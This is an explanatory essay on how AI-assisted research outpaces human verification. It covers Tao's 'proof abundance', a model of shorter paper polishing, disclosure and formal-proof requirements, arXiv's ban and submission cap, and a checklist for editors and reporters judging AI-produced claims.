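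AI has reduced the work of producing results more than the work of checking them. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) describes the second round of First Proof, in which four AI systems tried ten new problems. Seven of the problems received an acceptable proof from at least one system, at a computing cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. Experts still had to referee the solutions for correctness and clarity.

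Tao calls this a move from proof scarcity to proof abundance. After someone finds a proof, other people have to verify it, explain it clearly, use it in their own work and eventually put it in textbooks. If only finding proofs gets faster, unread proofs accumulate. Bloom's website already lists dozens of AI-generated proofs of Erdős problems. Many are probably right, but for a substantial number, no expert has volunteered to vouch for the proof, and some submitters say they are not qualified to.

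Editors also used to be able to judge a paper partly by its writing. Before language models, papers with more complex prose were more likely to get through peer review. Among papers written with AI, they are now less likely to, according to AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question*, a report on a study by Kusumegi and colleagues in *Science*. Scientists who adopted language models published 30% to 80% faster. At the journal *Organization Science*, submissions have risen 42% since November 2022, and editors reject manuscripts more often when they contain more AI text.

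Scientists may not spend the time they save with AI on making each paper better. Duede, Gross and colleagues (2026) show why with a simple mathematical model in *The unintended consequences of large language models*. In the model, a researcher spends some time finding out whether a project is promising, then does unavoidable work such as drawing figures, and can then keep improving the paper, with diminishing returns. The researcher does best to stop when another week of improvement would add less than a week spent on new projects. If AI shortens the early stages, a week spent on new projects adds more, so the researcher stops sooner.

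An example with invented numbers illustrates how large the effect could be. Suppose all projects have the same potential, and one month of improvement achieves 63% of it, two months 86% and three months 95%. If the early stages take four months, a researcher maximises total output by improving each paper for about 1.9 months. That gives two papers a year, each at 86% of its potential. If AI cuts the early stages to one month, the best improvement time falls to about 1.1 months, which gives 5.6 papers a year at 68%. This is sensible for the researcher, whose total output more than doubles, but reviewers now have nearly three times as many papers to check, and each is less finished.

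Duede and colleagues assume that AI makes no mistakes, so real papers could be worse than they predict. They also find that the effect reverses if AI speeds up the improvement stage, because each week spent improving a paper then achieves more. Journals can use this by requiring improvements that AI makes faster, such as a formal proof or code that reruns the analysis from the raw data.

Journals could also use AI to decide which papers to send to referees. Suppose a journal gets 1,000 submissions, 100 of them good, and has enough referees to review 300. A filter that removes 80% of the bad papers and 5% of the good ones would leave 180 bad papers and 95 good ones, few enough for the referees to review. Journals would have reason to allow appeals, since the filter would also remove five good papers.

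Current models may not be accurate enough to review papers. In 2026 Le Guellec and colleagues had four of them review 200 recently published papers, each with a deliberate error added. Most of the reviews missed the error. GPT-5.6 rejected every paper, while Gemini 3.7 Flash asked for only minor revisions to most. Automatic filters are more reliable on narrow questions, such as whether every reference exists or the Lean file compiles. Tao expects such filters to be useful but does not think they can replace human referees.

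### Six requirements and what they cost

Mathematicians have gone furthest in writing down what people should release with an AI-assisted result. Most of these requirements would suit other fields too.

| Requirement | Who backs or practises it | Main cost | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of AI use, with prompts and logs | Leiden Declaration and Tao, for naming the tools | Minutes for a statement; more to store logs and remove private data | Whether the result is right |
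| Number of problems attempted as well as solved | *From Solvers to Research* | Publicity for failures, and agreement on what counts as an attempt | Which of the successes are right |
| A formal proof alongside the prose | Leiden Declaration, where feasible | A few hundred dollars for some machine-written proofs, far more for others | Whether the result is new or important |
| Outside review before publicity | Leiden Declaration; OpenAI for some results | Weeks of experts' time, and the risk that a rival publishes first | Errors that the chosen experts miss |
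| A named person answerable for each claim | arXiv, Leiden Declaration and Tao | Results that nobody can explain have to wait | Whether that person did the checking |
| A public record of corrections | OpenAI, for its 722 manuscripts | Staff time and some embarrassment | Errors that nobody has found |

A disclosure is useful only if it is specific. Duede and colleagues write that they produced all their proofs themselves. They report that two of the four got suggestions for proof strategies from named versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, a third used Claude Fable 5 to look for mistakes, and the fourth used no language model. A referee can tell from this that the proofs are worth working through by hand. A referee can't act on a sentence such as "AI tools assisted with this work."

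If editors treat disclosure of AI use as a reason to reject papers, authors will stop disclosing it. Tao thinks covert use by authors who fear their colleagues' criticism must be avoided at all costs. An editor can reasonably ask for more checks after reading that an AI agent chose the analysis, but should not penalize the disclosure itself.

Luo and colleagues found that flaws in AI-written research are much easier to detect with logs, which is fairly direct evidence for requiring them. Companies may have good reasons not to publish full logs, since prompts can contain trade secrets or a user's private data. They could instead publish the number of runs and let a referee read the log in confidence.

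Counts of attempts are easy to manipulate unless everyone agrees on what to count. A company could try a problem 500 times and call it one attempt, or leave out a run it stopped early. It should therefore report the number of problems, the runs per problem and the total spent. OpenAI gave the number of problems behind its 722 manuscripts, which is more than most announcements include.

The company usually chooses the outside reviewers, which weakens their review. It can partly fix this by asking a mathematical society or a journal to pick one of them. It can also publish what each reviewer checked, since "three experts verified the proof" could mean that each read all of it or only a third.

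Naming a person means nothing unless that person understands the result. Tao suggests that authors should not publish unless they could give a clear, expert-level talk on the work, and he regards a proof that no human can explain as incomplete even if Lean accepts it. This standard makes more sense for journals, whose readers mostly want to use the ideas, than as a test of truth. It seems too strict for that, because Lean's check doesn't depend on whether anyone can explain the proof. A registry of formal proofs could hold the unexplained ones until somebody works them out.

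Martin Hairer, a Fields medallist, has a routine that would prepare an author for such a talk. *From Solvers to Research* describes how he tries to break the argument, traces where its ideas came from, rewrites it in his own words and discloses any AI use that materially affected the mathematics.

Corrections need to reach the people who saw the original claim. When Kevin Weil deleted his post about ten Erdős problems, people who had already read it got no notice that it was wrong. A correction attached to the original announcement, with links to every later paper that relied on the result, would do more good than deletion.

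### arXiv's ban and its cap

arXiv has gone beyond recommendations. In May 2026 it announced a one-year ban for authors whose submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a language model's output. The wording, reproduced by FlowingData (2026), makes authors responsible for everything in the paper however they produced it. Typical evidence is an invented reference or a leftover message from the model, such as an instruction to fill in the real numbers. The reasoning is that if nobody noticed something so obvious, readers can't trust the rest.

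As first announced, the penalty also required all of an author's later submissions to pass peer review elsewhere first. In July, Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that arXiv imposes this condition only in some cases, depending on the offence, and typically lifts it after three accepted papers. arXiv normally holds all the co-authors responsible, but some submitters have listed people, or whole scientific collaborations, without asking them. An archive could prevent this by emailing every listed author and waiting for them to confirm.

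The ban targets carelessness, which is easier to prove than error, so a careful author can delete the leftover message and still submit a worthless paper. Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). Counting the invented citations in papers from 2027, as Zhao and colleagues did for earlier papers, would show whether the ban has helped.

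On 1 October arXiv added a cap of two submissions a month, which Boboris describes as a stopgap while it improves its moderation. telescoper (2026), an astrophysics blogger, points out that the cap applies only to the author who submits a paper, so large groups can take turns. Just over 20,000 people submitting two papers each would also match September's total, so the cap will reduce the load only if a large share of the growth comes from people who submit more than two a month. It is too early to tell, but arXiv could find out by publishing how many papers each submitter sent before and after the change.

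Journals mostly rely on disclosure. Since 2023 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, has told authors to disclose their use of AI and not to list a chatbot as an author, because a chatbot can't take responsibility for the work. These rules establish who is responsible for an error, but editors still have to find it.

### Guard rails and who they keep out

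The biologist Prachee Avasthi (2026) thinks arXiv made a serious mistake by capping submissions. Each submitter is limited to two papers a month, including rejected ones, and can have only three under consideration at once. Avasthi argues that a researcher with AI tools and an automated laboratory can now go from one question to the next in days, and that this is still human science because people choose the questions and judge the answers. Under the cap, how much of that work enters the record depends on how much free time volunteers have.

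This is a real drawback, but anyone can post a paper on their own website. An arXiv listing is worth more partly because a moderator has looked at the paper, and moderators' attention has run short. An archive could partly address Avasthi's objection by raising the cap for authors whose earlier papers needed no correction, or who supply a formal proof.

The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett worry more about what happens without restraint. In Nature's *The uncritical adoption of AI in science is alarming*, they call for guard rails, partly out of concern that automation can keep people from acquiring skills and expertise. That would make the shortage of checkers worse, because a student who has never struggled through an analysis is less likely to notice when an agent's analysis is wrong. In a separate essay, Crockett (2026) argues that commercial interests have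 always been in tension with science's communal values, and that the technology industry increases this tension by trying to turn the production of knowledge into a commodity.

People without a university post have reason to worry about safeguards, since institutions under pressure tend to rely on credentials. A rule that only academics may submit would have excluded Barreto and Price, who helped to solve two Erdős problems. A ban on AI-polished prose would most harm researchers who are not native English speakers, the group that language models sped up most in the study by Kusumegi and colleagues. The Leiden Declaration recommends welcoming newcomers and making the field's standards explicit, so that outsiders know what they have to meet.

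Requirements on the paper rather than its author avoid most of this unfairness. Anyone who can afford the computing can supply a Lean file, a log or a working script. Tao's talk requirement is harder on amateurs such as Price, but they can publish with mathematicians who can explain the proof.

### A checklist for someone with a day to decide

1. Write the claim as one sentence that could turn out to be false, without comparing it to a famous discovery. If the people announcing it won't agree to any such sentence, stop there.

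2. Ask for the paper and the proof files, data or code. Write down anything they refuse to send.

3. Find out who answers for the claim, and ask that person to explain the hardest step. Someone who can only repeat the press release is the wrong person.

4. Run the quickest check that could sink the claim. For a counterexample, have someone do the calculation. For a formal proof, ask a Lean user to compile it, list its axioms and translate the final statement into English. For a statistical result, ask how many analyses the agent ran and whether the effect returned in new data. For an experiment, ask what the control showed and whether the person taking the readings knew which sample was which.

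5. Ask how many problems or experiments the system tried, and what people told it along the way.

6. Call two specialists in exactly this subject, including one whom the company did not suggest. Ask whether they have read the work, what they would check first, and whether they have seen the result before under any name.

7. Look for a newer version or a correction just before publishing.

8. Choose the wording or decision from the evidence in hand, even if a competitor is about to publish.

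| Evidence by the end of the day | What a reporter can write | What a journal editor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Someone independent has repeated the decisive calculation | The claim is true | Send it to a referee to judge its novelty and importance |
| Lean accepts the proof, and a specialist confirms that the statement matches the claim | They have proved it | Send it for review and ask for a readable explanation |
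| Specialists have read part of an informal proof and found no error | They have announced a proof, which specialists are checking | Send it for review and allow extra time |
| The data and methods are public, but nobody has repeated the work | They report the effect, and nobody has yet confirmed it | Send it for review and ask for a blind repeat or a test on new data |
| Only the announcement and the company's own experts | Nothing yet, or that outsiders have not been able to check it | Return it with a list of what is missing |
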